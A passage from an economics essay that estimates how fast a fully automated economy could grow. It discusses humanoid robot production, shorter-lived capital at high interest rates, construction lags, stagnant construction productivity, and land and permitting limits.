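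The model also assumes that automation is mature from the first day, so robots already work well and investors start redirecting capital at once. Binder accepts that a real transition would start more slowly, but points out that the economy will probably have moved some way towards automation and capital goods before AI can do everything, which would shorten the wait.

Investors seem to expect AI to speed up growth, but not enough to double output within a few years. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the growth that would justify current investment in AI. They find 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030, and an expected long-run rate of about 7% a year. The range is too wide to settle much, and it concerns national income rather than physical output. Still, Binder's transition would require much more investment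 than AI receives now.

Dividing the economy into only 71 sectors may also hide some shortages. American statistics at this level of detail group computer chips with phones and measuring instruments, so in the model, phone factories can make up for a shortage of advanced chip factories. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* suggested that chip production might be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, though probably not enough to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that this was unlikely because chips are such a small part of the capital stock, but agreed that a larger sector could hide the problem.

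### Whether the robots would arrive in time

The robot numbers are easier to check. In the 71-sector model, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years at emergency utilization, and hundreds of millions after eight. Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, instead look at how fast factories and component suppliers could expand if humanoid robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

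Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Shortages of cameras, batteries and bearings would not prevent them from making many more, because other industries already buy these parts in enormous quantities. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type and four of another for its larger joints. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of these reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, thirty times as many as in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands would need several times more reducers, although the ones in fingers are smaller.

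Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Past emergencies give some idea of how fast industry can expand. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25-fold before it. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with the government paying.

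Denain and Rivière suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when they expect production to be about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

These are yearly production rates, while Binder counts robots in use. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million a year over those three years, and continued at that rate for a fourth, about 13 to 28 million robots would be built in total. Binder's 20 million is near the middle of that range. With the more cautious range of 1.5 to 3 million a year, the total would be only 4 to 8 million.

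Binder's robot numbers are somewhat optimistic but not absurd. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building more robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

The agreement doesn't extend to the rest of the transition. Robots are a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs, and in Binder's model they don't hold it back. A country could have 20 million capable robots in the fourth year of the transition and still be waiting for the power stations to run its new factories.

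## Why a fast-growing economy would build for shorter lives

The factories and power stations of a fast-growing economy would not need to last as long as today's. Owners partly choose how long a building will last before building it. A warehouse with a heavy steel frame can last sixty years, while one with a light frame and a fabric cover might need replacing after ten, but both keep goods dry. Machines have no single natural lifespan either. BEA assumes that metalworking machines last about twice as long in a steelworks as in a car plant.

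A durable design costs more at the start and saves money later. That is often worthwhile when interest rates are low, but it usually wouldn't be in an economy that doubled every year or so.

### Two sheds

Suppose a company can buy a durable shed for $100,000 that lasts 40 years, or a cheap one of the same size for $60,000 that lasts 10. The yearly cost of either is

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

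The interest rate is what the money could earn elsewhere. The depreciation rate in this example is one divided by the shed's life, which is 2.5% for the durable shed and 10% for the cheap one. Economists call the result the user cost of capital, and the version in Bitros and Nadiri (2017) also includes taxes.

| Interest rate | Durable shed, per year | Cheap shed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7,500 | $9,000 |
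| 60% | $62,500 | $42,000 |

The ranking reverses because the $40,000 the company saves by buying the cheap shed grows much faster at the higher interest rate. At 5%, it grows to about $66,000 in ten years, enough for a second shed with only $6,000 left towards a third. At 60%, it grows to about $16 million, enough for nearly 270 sheds.

With these prices, the two sheds cost the same per year at an interest rate of 8.75%. (Lasky's formula for the capital charge gives different yearly costs but almost the same crossover, 8.7%.) The prices are invented, but they suggest that cheap designs could cost less per year long before growth reached its maximum. At an interest rate of 16%, in line with average growth during a slow first doubling of the economy, the cheap shed would cost $15,600 a year and the durable one $18,500.

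An expected fall in construction costs works like a higher interest rate, because a company that buys a 40-year shed today misses the chance to buy a cheaper one later. Even at 5% interest, the cheap shed would be the better buy if the company expected prices to fall by more than 3.75% a year.

Very short lives don't save money, though. A $30,000 shed that lasted only a year would cost $48,000 a year at 60% interest, more than the ten-year shed. Dercuano, an online engineering notebook, similarly argues that the growth of machines that copy themselves depends on how long they last as well as how quickly they can make copies. If they break down before replacing themselves, their number shrinks.

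Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that explosive growth from AI would cause high real interest rates under every mainstream economic model. They find that real interest rates have historically tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. They also argue that market prices at the time were inconsistent with AI timelines of ten years or less. As long as companies can borrow at ordinary rates, they will keep choosing durable designs, so the last conventional factories to open before full automation would probably be solid enough to stand for decades.

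### What shorter lives would add to growth

Binder estimates how much an automated economy would gain by choosing cheaper, shorter-lived capital. The estimate needs a "wear function", which describes how much sooner a cheaper design wears out. Binder assumes that builders already choose the cheapest design at today's interest rate of about 5%. If d is today's depreciation rate and r is today's interest rate, the function amounts to

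new depreciation rate = d × (old price / new price)^(1 + r/d)

For a building that costs $100 and depreciates at 3% a year, it gives these results:

| Price of the building | Depreciation per year | Yearly cost at 5% interest | Yearly cost at 60% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.0% | $8.00 | $63.00 |
| $90 | 4.0% | $8.08 | $57.60 |
| $80 | 5.4% | $8.35 | $52.40 |
| $60 | 11.7% | $10.00 | $43.00 |
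| $40 | 34.5% | $15.80 | $37.80 |

Cutting the price by 10% barely changes the yearly cost at 5% interest but lowers it by nearly 9% at 60%. Under the formula, the best building in the last row loses a third of its value every year, but Binder considers such extreme results very unrealistic.

The formula's assumption that companies choose designs on cost alone is also doubtful, since building codes, appearance and resale value affect the choice too. If companies build more solidly than they need to at today's interest rates, cheaper designs might shorten a building's life by less than the formula implies.

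To keep the estimate realistic, Binder limits how much cheaper each type of capital can become. With short construction lags, growth rises from 68% to just under 85% a year if every type reaches its limit, and the doubling time falls from about twelve months to ten. Structures account for roughly half of the gain, and road vehicles and machinery for much of the rest. Adding other changes, such as removing offices and using more labour-intensive methods, raises growth to 128% a year with a moderate assumption about durability and 141% at the limits. Shorter lives would therefore speed up growth, but it would be fast without them.

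The limits are weak evidence. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, produced them by listing the main components of each type of capital, judging which ones had room for savings and picking a number. Binder says no empirical figures support them. Binder trusts the total more than the individual numbers, because most types of capital have a core that can't become much cheaper. But if Claude was consistently too optimistic about the rest, adding up the estimates would not remove the error.

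The tradeoff between durability and the resources needed to build doesn't depend on interest rates, as the two-industry economy described earlier shows. If its machines took half as much steel and factory capacity to make, but wore out at 30% a year instead of 10%, the economy would grow by 70% a year instead of 40%.

Machines would also wear out sooner because they would run for more hours. Moving parts wear down with use, although pipelines and buildings decay mostly through weather and corrosion. BEA's annual depreciation rates don't depend on how hard a machine works, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies them without adjusting for use. If all capital instead wore out in proportion to its output, maximum growth at emergency utilization would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, a small loss compared with the gain from running for longer.

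### Parts that can't become much cheaper

A foundation has to carry the weight of a building and its machines from the first day, so planning to abandon the building after ten years saves little concrete. A power line's conductor has to be thick enough to carry the current without overheating. Furnace linings have to survive the heat, and past a certain temperature they fail abruptly. Aircraft have to pass safety certification however briefly the owner plans to fly them.

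In cases like these, buildings last a long time largely because they were built to be strong. A frame that can hold a metre of snow in its first winter can probably still hold it in its thirtieth.

Claude estimates that the capital needed for the same output could fall least for power and communication structures, other infrastructure, aircraft and ships. It could fall most for broadcasting equipment, by 37%, and computers, by a third. Each of these two adds less than half a percentage point to growth because it makes up so little of the capital stock.

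Factories and warehouses could become more disposable, but there is much less scope for this with power lines and bridges. That counts against the idea, in Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, that a fast-growing economy would build "cheap, disposable, infrastructure". Electricity is also one of the worst shortages in Binder's model of the transition, so cheap designs would be least useful for some of the capacity the economy needed most urgently.

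### Writing off a chip factory in a year

Even a very expensive plant can be worth building for a short life if its output is valuable enough. The independent researcher Carl Shulman applies this argument to chip factories in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much.

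Shulman thinks buyers could afford a large price rise. An H100, an AI chip designed by Nvidia, cost about $30,000 at the time of the interview, and Shulman puts its computing power close to that of a human brain. If AI software let an H100 do work worth $100 an hour, the chip would pay for itself in 300 hours. At 2.4 times the price, that would take about 730 hours, or a month of continuous running. The price rise would probably be smaller, because a good part of an H100's price goes to Nvidia rather than TSMC. Replacing a chip factory after a year could be profitable in a fast-growing economy, though it would be "profligate waste" in today's.

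The argument relies on AI work staying valuable. As companies built more chips, competition between AI workers would push down the price of their work. At $8 an hour, the more expensive chip would need just over a year to pay for itself, and writing off the factory that made it would look much less attractive. Most plant never has such a large margin. The old warehouse with robots earned $2.50 a pallet, and no plausible shortage of storage would let its owner pay for a new building every year.

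According to Shulman, manufacturers in a fast-growing economy would also prefer designs they could make quickly, even if these were less efficient over ten years. Some AI companies already use temporary structures for data centres. Quick payback makes expansion less risky, because a factory that had paid for itself in its first year could survive a slump in its second. Shulman thinks TSMC and its suppliers now expand cautiously because a fall in demand could leave them with expensive factories and too little work.

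### What this means for turnover

Buildings have long service lives partly because growth has been slow. BEA's depreciation rates of 2% to 3% for structures are based on buildings that companies chose when interest rates were low and their industries grew by a few per cent a year. A forecast that combines very fast growth with today's service lives for new buildings is therefore inconsistent.

The choice to build for shorter lives applies only to new capital, though. The brick factory already exists and will last as long as it would have anyway. Shorter-lived new buildings reduce old capital's share of the total stock only if they also make the total grow faster.

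Cheaper, shorter-lived buildings wouldn't do much to push old ones out of use either. In the earlier warehouse example, an interest rate of 60% raised the capital charge on a new building to about $47 a pallet. A design that cost 40% less and lasted ten years would lower that to about $28, but the owner would still keep the old warehouse because robots could run it for $4.50 a pallet.

Buildings with shorter lives would make it easier to adopt new production methods. A company whose sheds last ten years has to rebuild soon anyway and can change the layout when it does, unlike the millers who were stuck with their waterwheels. If automated production methods kept improving, that flexibility could be worth more than the money saved by building short-lived sheds.

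### Materials, waste and safety

Short-lived buildings would be wasteful in an economy that isn't growing. Keeping one shed in service costs $2,500 a year in replacements if the shed is durable and $6,000 if it is cheap. If material use is proportional to price, the cheap design needs 2.4 times as much material.

At 60% growth the comparison reverses, because most construction adds to the stock instead of replacing it. For every shed in use, the economy has to build $62,500 worth of durable sheds or $42,000 worth of cheap ones each year, so the cheap design needs about a third less material. These figures match those in the first table because the growth rate replaces the interest rate. Price is only a rough guide to materials, since a shed might be cheap because it has less insulation or a simpler finish. But mining is only about 1% of output, according to Binder, so a moderate increase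 in material use would not cost much.

Waste would be slow to appear. At 60% growth, an economy whose sheds last ten years would build about 400 sheds for each one it scrapped. Scrap would grow as quickly as new construction but remain small beside it. Dercuano suggests that recycling would replace many repairs, which would work better for steel frames than for concrete or coated fabric.

Safety rules would limit how flimsy buildings could be, though there is a reasonable case for relaxing some of them. A storm that comes once in fifty years on average has an 18% chance of hitting within ten years and a 55% chance within forty, so a ten-year building can be slightly weaker and still have the same lifetime risk. A factory staffed by robots also has nobody inside to hurt. But for neighbours, who could be hurt if a roof blows off or a chemical tank bursts, the yearly risk matters, and a shorter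 planned life doesn't reduce it. Replacing one forty-year plant with four ten-year plants in a row, each weaker than the original, would expose the people nearby to more danger.

### If growth slowed

The greatest risk is building cheaply in the expectation of fast growth and then not getting it. Suppose an economy built only sheds that last ten years while growing at 60% a year, and growth then stopped. Half of the sheds would be less than 1.2 years old at that point. After six years, only about 9% would have worn out. The rest would wear out over the next four years, with half of the entire stock going in the last fourteen months.

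Interest rates would presumably have fallen by then, so most owners would want durable replacements at $100,000 each. The construction industry had built that many sheds in a similar time before, but it would have had very little work in the first few years after growth stopped. Its cranes and factories, also bought for short lives, might have worn out in the meantime. Owners could avoid the rush by spreading the replacements over the decade, but the first owners to rebuild would have to pay for new sheds while their old ones were still sound.

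## Construction time

Builders can also finish a light shed sooner than a heavy one, which is worth little when growth is slow and interest rates are low. Suppose a company pays $10 million for a factory that opens two years later. At a continuously compounded interest rate of 5%, it gives up about $1 million that the money could have earned. At 60%, it gives up $23 million, so the factory effectively costs more than three times its price.

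Construction delays are already expensive for some companies. A one-gigawatt AI data centre earns an estimated $29 million a day once running, according to Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center*, and finishing six months earlier or later can change its revenue by more than $2 billion.

When factories build other factories, construction delays also slow the economy's growth, because a half-finished factory can't make machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives construction time as one reason to expect robots to multiply more slowly than AI software improves, since building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

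### How a delay slows growth

The simplest case is an economy that makes only machines, which never wear out. Each dollar's worth of working machines makes *a* dollars' worth of new machines a year, and the economy reinvests all of them. If new machines start working immediately, the stock grows at rate *a*.

Now suppose new machines start work only after a construction lag of L years. The machines that start work today are the ones that the economy made L years ago, when it had fewer machines to make them with. If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

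g = a × e^(−gL)

The unknown g is on both sides of the equation, but a few rounds of guessing will find it. Suppose a = 0.8 and the lag is half a year. If the economy grew at 80% a year, its stock half a year ago would have been 33% smaller than today's, and the machines made then would support growth of only 54%. At 54% growth, the stock half a year ago would have been closer to today's, which would support growth of 61%. Further guesses settle at 59%.

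With a lag of two years, growth is 38%. The economy more than doubles while a factory is being built, so the finished factory adds less than half as much in percentage terms as it would have at the start. The same delay has little effect on an economy with a = 0.03, where it lowers growth only from 3% to 2.8%.

The table shows what happens if machines become twice as productive.

| Construction lag | Growth, a = 0.8 | Growth, a = 1.6 | Gain from doubling productivity |
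|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 160% | 100% |
| 6 months | 59% | 98% | 65% |
| 1 year | 49% | 75% | 54% |
| 2 years | 38% | 54% | 44% |
| 5 years | 24% | 32% | 34% |

Better machines raise growth less when the construction lag is long. The economy builds more each year, but it also grows more before each factory opens, so each factory is smaller relative to the economy by then. With a five-year lag, even machines ten times as productive would raise growth only from 24% to 54%.

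With a = 0.8, halving the construction lag raises growth more than doubling productivity does only if the lag is longer than about three and a half years. Most factories take less time than that to build. With a two-year lag, halving the lag raises growth to 49%, while doubling productivity raises it to 54%. With a five-year lag, halving the lag raises growth to 34%, while doubling productivity raises it to 32%.

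### Why only about half of the building time counts

The effective lag between spending on a factory and using it is about half the construction time, because builders spread the spending over the project. If a project takes a year and spending is even, builders pour the foundations twelve months before the factory opens and install the last machine just before it opens. The average dollar is spent six months before opening.

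A month of testing adds about as much to the effective lag as two months of building, because all of the factory's capital sits idle during testing, while on average only about half of it is in place during construction. A plant that takes a year to build and another three months to get working therefore has an effective lag of nine months.

Planning time matters less than either. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024) found in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* that developers of American commercial buildings spend about a year and a half planning before they start to build, and abandon roughly 40% of projects at that stage. But a plan ties up hardly any steel or concrete, and a company that expects growth can plan its next factory while it builds the current one. Few companies would have plans ready, though, if full automation arrived suddenly.

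### Delays in the 398-sector calculation

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the whole American economy. It treats each good that arrives late as if it cost more, by a factor of e^(gL), and then recalculates the growth rate until the two agree. Structures and equipment have separate lags. These are the results for emergency utilization, including the cost of robots and computing but before any increase in the cost of mining and energy:

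| Equipment lag | Structures: no lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 73% | 68% | 60% | 49% |
| 5 weeks | 75% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 48% |
| 3 months | 70% | 66% | 63% | 57% | 47% |
| 6 months | 64% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 46% |

If everything takes six months to build, growth is 58%, almost exactly what the one-product formula gives. Equipment delays reduce growth about as much as building delays, because equipment and buildings each make up about half of the capital in the fastest-growing economy. Faster construction therefore helps less than one might expect if the machines arrive six months after the building is finished.

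The 59% used in the earlier calculations is based on assumed lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. A six-month lag corresponds to a year of construction. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months, which would shorten the lag to two to three months and raise growth by roughly four percentage points.

Binder's later, faster estimates give each sector its own lag and assume no permit delays and the quickest construction on record. They also leave out order backlogs, which can make buyers wait years for a large power transformer that takes about three months to make.

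A long wait for a machine can come from a backlog of orders rather than a long building time. The machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the chip factory, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. Customers wait 12 to 18 months because the only manufacturer, the Dutch company ASML, makes about 65 a year. A longer backlog would make each customer wait longer, but it would not reduce the number of machines delivered each year or tie up more materials. The remedy is to make more machines, as djbinder replied to a commenter worried about chips.

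Leaving out backlogs is therefore reasonable for an economy that has been growing quickly for years, since suppliers would have expanded along with their customers. But it underestimates construction time in the first few years, when backlogs would be longest.

Some waiting has physical causes. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction (Practical Engineering, 2025). Builders can use additives to change how quickly it sets, but cold weather slows the reaction and extra workers can't speed it up. The lining of a new furnace has to dry and heat up slowly or it cracks. Refineries have to condition their catalysts, and chip factories need time to go from making mostly faulty chips to making mostly good ones. Binder adds a start-up delay for 19 industries of this kind and assumes that AI would cut it to about a third.

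These limits matter most when other work has to wait for them. Binder allows two weeks for concrete parts to cure at the factory that casts them. If a builder orders wall panels while the crew is still digging the foundations, those two weeks add nothing to the construction time. But a crew pouring a ten-storey frame on site has to wait for the concrete to harden at each floor.

### How long factories and power stations take now

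The figures for American factories come from the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion*, which covers private construction projects. The table compares manufacturing projects completed in 2021–2022 with those in an edition from about a decade earlier.

| Cost of project | About a decade earlier | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $250,000 | 4.6 months | 3.7 months |
| $250,000 to $1 million | 5.6 | 5.8 |
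| $1 million to $3 million | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| $3 million to $5 million | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| $5 million to $10 million | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| $10 million or more | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| All projects | 9.0 | 10.7 |

The largest projects seem to have become quicker, but they also became smaller. Their average cost fell from $68.6 million to $48.5 million, and by more than that after adjusting for inflation. Most other groups became slower. American nonresidential structures already took about 17 months on average between 1961 and 1991, so there is little sign of improvement over a longer period either.

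A building time of 17.9 months gives an effective lag of about nine months. According to the previous table, growth would then be about four percentage points lower than with a six-month lag. Today's construction times would therefore still allow very fast growth once the economy had the right mix of industries. They would slow growth more at the start, because the first doubling depends on several rounds of construction in a row.

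The usual example of fast construction is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* says took 168 days to build. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December, nearly a year later. That is still about a third less time than a large American project takes. But Tesla had already made the same car in California for two years, and it had strong support from Shanghai's city government and many suppliers nearby. A company building a new kind of factory would not have these advantages.

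Construction times vary much more for power stations. Builders can often complete a large solar farm in about a year, while an efficient gas-fired plant usually takes two to three. The third reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took ten years, from 2013 to 2023. Since electricity is the slowest of the important sectors to expand, the choice of power station could matter more than the speed of factory construction. A country that needs electricity quickly might choose solar farms even if a nuclear plant would be slightly cheaper over its lifetime.

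### American war plants in the 1940s

During the Second World War, the US government paid for new factories and bought everything they made. Chrysler began building a tank factory outside Detroit in September 1940 and completed its first tank there seven months later. In October 1943, work began on the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for atomic bombs. The reactor started up eleven months later, although nobody had built one of that size before.

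Hanford's reactor was simpler than a modern nuclear power station. It generated no electricity and had no containment building, and its cooling water went back into the Columbia River. But physical constraints alone can't explain the difference between eleven months and ten years. A good part of it must come from rules, safety standards and how much the customer was willing to pay for speed.

Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, in Michigan, is a less encouraging case. Ford started construction in April 1941 and was completing its first bombers in the autumn of 1942, but it didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. Putting up the building took less time than reaching that rate, because Ford then had to correct its tooling, train tens of thousands of workers and keep up with design changes. Robots would remove the need to train workers, and AI engineers might find the tooling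 mistakes sooner, but a factory making a complicated product for the first time would probably still open well below its planned output.

These plants also had priority for steel, machine tools and workers. If every project had the same priority, none would benefit from it. The wartime record is therefore good evidence of how fast a few hundred urgent projects can be built, but weaker evidence about an economy trying to build everything at once.

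### Fifty years without progress

Goolsbee and Syverson report in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022) that each American construction worker added about 40% less value in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for prices. By contrast, manufacturing workers became more than nine times as productive between 1950 and 2020. A lack of equipment does not explain construction's decline, because the capital stock of construction firms grew slightly faster than that of the economy as a whole.

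Much of the measured decline in construction productivity depends on the price index. When Goolsbee and Syverson adjust for general inflation instead of construction prices, productivity rises almost as fast as in the rest of the economy. They therefore also measure output by the number of houses built, which requires no price index. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 houses per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But houses were getting larger, so floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter of the growth rate of labour productivity in the whole economy. A steep fall in productivity is therefore doubtful, but there was clearly very little progress.

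As a result, buildings have become more expensive relative to machines. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) compares American prices in 2020 with those in 1970, adjusted for general inflation. A value of 1 means the price rose at the rate of general inflation.

| Type of capital | Price in 2020 (1970 = 1) |
|---|---|
| All equipment | 0.30 |
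| Computers | under 0.01 |
| Communication equipment | 0.06 |
| Electrical transmission equipment | 0.76 |
| General industrial machinery | 1.06 |
| Special industry machinery | 1.22 |
| All structures | 1.81 |
| Electric power structures | 1.72 |
| Factories | 1.74 |
| Warehouses | 1.87 |

Choi and Lee attribute about half of the rise in American construction prices relative to other prices since 1996 to falling productivity. They estimate that costlier structures have reduced annual growth per person by 0.50 percentage points since 1970, while cheaper equipment has added 1.32 points. If official statistics have missed improvements in the quality of buildings, the reduction could be as small as 0.25 points.

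The fall in equipment prices comes mostly from computers and communications. The machinery that factories use to make other goods has become slightly more expensive, so the expectation that AI will make physical capital cheap can't be based on a general trend towards cheaper machines.

None of this directly contradicts the 59% estimate, because Binder's calculation uses 2017 costs, which already reflect fifty years of disappointing progress in construction. The record is a better argument against forecasts that depend on buildings becoming much cheaper, such as the one in which an old warehouse closes because a new one costs so little to build.

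Labour productivity is also different from speed. A hundred people who finish a building in six months are as productive as fifty who take a year. Builders today have reason to prefer the smaller crew if it is easier to manage. If labour were nearly free and delay were expensive, they would use as many robots as could work without getting in each other's way.

### Whether AI would remove the causes

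Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, argues that construction productivity has stagnated mainly because of the nature of the work. Manufacturers improve a process by repeating it, but builders have less chance to do so because sites differ in slope, soil, climate and local rules, and because they produce fewer units. Americans buy about 15 million cars a year but only about a million new single-family homes, and most other types of building are far rarer. Building a house took about 85 hours of labour per 100 square feet in 1962, and modern estimates are 86.5 hours.

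Ordinary automation has failed in construction because a machine that does the same thing every time is of little use where the job changes every week. A robot that could adapt as well as a bricklayer wouldn't have this problem, and the factory making the robots would get economies of scale even if every building were different. Full automation would therefore, almost by definition, remove what Potter considers one of the main obstacles.

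AI should also help with coordination. According to Potter, subcontractors often work from sparse drawings and fill in the rest from shared habits, so a new method requires extra design work and retraining, and risks a large overspend. AI designers could draw every joint and pipe at little cost, and once one crew had learned a new method, all the others could use it too.

Building in factories has saved less money than its supporters hoped. The parts need extra strength for transport and extra connections on site, and lorries can't carry bulky modules much further than a day's drive at a reasonable cost. The modules would still be bulky with AI, but speed would become the main reason to build in factories. One crew could make the walls while another prepared the ground, and in an economy growing at 60% a year, saving three months would justify paying roughly 15% more for the whole building.

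The cost of materials is harder to reduce. Materials make up about half the cost of building a house, and Potter points out that lumber, drywall and concrete are already about as cheap by weight as anything people make. Free labour on site would remove the other half. Cheap labour in quarries, sawmills and cement works would also lower material prices, but energy and machinery would still cost money. Potter also blames regulation, which is largely independent of the builders' abilities.

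The simplest way to build faster would be to work longer hours. American construction runs for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, according to the data behind Binder's estimates. If a large factory takes 17.9 months and all of that is working time, crews working around the clock could finish it in a little over four months, in the middle of Binder's range. If a third of the time is spent waiting for concrete, deliveries and inspections, and that waiting can't be shortened, the total is nearly nine months. Robots would therefore have to eliminate most of the waiting, as well as work through the night, to finish within Binder's range.

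### Robots on building sites

The robots that contractors use today are much more limited. Most do a single repetitive job, such as printing the floor plan onto bare concrete, finishing drywall, driving piles or lifting solar panels into place. People still set them up, move them around the site and do the work that comes before and after.

A robot of this kind can do its job very quickly without changing the opening date much. If finishing the drywall takes 5% of a project's schedule and a robot does it in half the time, the building opens 2.5% sooner, or about two weeks earlier on an 18-month project. If the drywall crew was already waiting on another trade, the building opens no sooner. Large time savings would come only after robots could do nearly every job on the site, much as output in the weak-links model rises steeply only when few human tasks are left.

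Solar farms are the best prospect for speeding up construction early. A large one needs tens of thousands of nearly identical piles and panels on open ground, so the work is about as repetitive as construction gets. A robot that can only drive piles and mount panels could speed up a good part of the project. The finished farm would also add to the supply of electricity, a shortage of which would hold back the rest of an automated economy.

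## Land and permission to build

A robot crew that can build a solar farm in a few months still needs a site. The country might run out of land, the spare land might be far from power lines, railways and ports, or the law might forbid building on land that is empty and well connected. The manufacturer with the field has room for a second factory, but can't build it there if the county zones the field for farming.

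### How many doublings would fit

American manufacturers had 12.4 billion square feet of floor space in 2022, according to a US Energy Information Administration survey (*Enclosed floorspace and number of establishment buildings, 2022*, 2026). That is about 284,000 acres, slightly less than the area of the city of Los Angeles. Factory sites also include yards, car parks and outdoor equipment, and the survey leaves out separate warehouses. If each acre of floor needs ten acres of site, which is a generous guess, American factories take up about 2.8 million acres.

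Grazing land is the obvious place for more factories. *Major Uses of Land in the United States, 2017* (Winters-Michaud, Haro and colleagues, 2024) puts pasture and rangeland at 659 million acres, or 29% of the country. If a tenth of that land went to factories, their sites could grow from 2.8 million acres to 68.7 million, a 24-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings.

| Grazing land used for factories | Increase in factory space | Doublings | Time to fill it at 59% a year |
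|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 times | 1.7 | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 24 times | 4.6 | 5.4 years |
| All of it | 233 times | 7.9 | 9.2 years |

The last column assumes that factory space grows as fast as the capital stock. Running plants longer hours or building upwards would make the land last longer. At ordinary growth of 3% a year, a tenth of the grazing land would last more than a century.

Solar farms need much more land than factories. *Renewable Energy Technical Potential and Supply Curves for the Contiguous United States* (Lopez, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the country solar farms could cover under three sets of rules. "Open access" excludes only physical obstacles and legally protected land. "Reference access" also applies existing regulations and local ordinances, and assumes places without an ordinance adopt a typical one. "Limited access" instead assumes those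 places adopt one of the strictest ordinances, and adds further environmental and military exclusions.

For comparison, large American solar farms had a capacity of about 143 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. This figure follows from the official forecast in NAM's *EIA*, a summary by the National Association of Manufacturers. These farms supplied only about 7% of American electricity, so the table also shows how many times total electricity output could double if all of it came from solar power. (A terawatt, or TW, is 1,000 GW.)

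| Siting rules | Area available (million km²) | Solar capacity | Doublings of today's solar capacity | Doublings of today's total electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 5.77 | 185 TW | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Reference access | 2.37 | 76 TW | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Limited access | 1.08 | 35 TW | 7.9 | 4.3 |

The last column is more worrying. If electricity use grew by 59% a year, solar farms would fill all the available land in a little over six years under the reference rules and in five under the limited rules. By then, the economy would be using 20 to 40 times as much electricity as it does today. It could keep growing by using power sources that need less land or by building abroad.

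Stricter rules limit growth less than the loss of land suggests. Compared with open access, the reference rules remove 59% of the land available to solar farms, and the limited rules remove 81%. These losses reduce possible growth by only 1.3 and 2.4 doublings respectively, or about one and a half and three years at the maximum rate. The effect varies a lot between states, with the reference rules removing three quarters of the open-access land in California and less than half in Arizona.

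*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* compares the world's current power use of 18 TW with the 6,000 TW that solar panels could supply if they covered all land. Reaching that limit would take a little over eight doublings, or ten years of growth at 59%. The practical limit is lower, because people would want to keep fields and forests free of panels. Land area therefore can't explain a slow start, but growth at the maximum rate would make land a serious problem within about a decade.

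### Land in the right place

An automated factory could operate on much of the land that is poorly suited to today's factories, because it wouldn't need a nearby town to supply workers or roads that can handle commuter traffic. It would still need electricity and a way to bring in materials and send out products, and some plants would also need a lot of water.

Connecting a remote site to the grid is relatively inexpensive. Lopez and colleagues report that American solar projects recently paid about $200,000 per megawatt for a grid connection. This adds about a fifth to the cost of the solar farm itself, which is about $1 million per megawatt in their calculations. Delays are a bigger problem than cost at present, since projects can wait years for a connection.

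Distance matters more when growth is very fast. *Part 4* describes a stripped-down solar power system with storage that, in 4.3 days, could generate as much energy as was used to make it, if it stood beside the factory it powered. With 1,000 km of power line, this would take 10.4 days. An automated economy would therefore have good reason to put its factories next to its solar farms, on cheap and sunny land.

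Industries that depend on ports are harder to move. A steelworks that imports ore by sea would have to pay to carry the ore to a desert site, and factories and warehouses already occupy much of the land around good harbours. In such places, replacing old buildings may be the only way to get a site.

### What happens when land runs short

A fixed factor is an input, such as land, that nobody can produce more of. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that if land is essential and other inputs are poor substitutes for it, growth in a fully automated economy would eventually stop, however many machines the economy builds. Landowners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

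An example shows how this happens. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and land, σ, is 1/2 and landowners start with 5% of income. If the economy has K times as much capital as today, robots included, and the same amount of land, then

output relative to today = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05)

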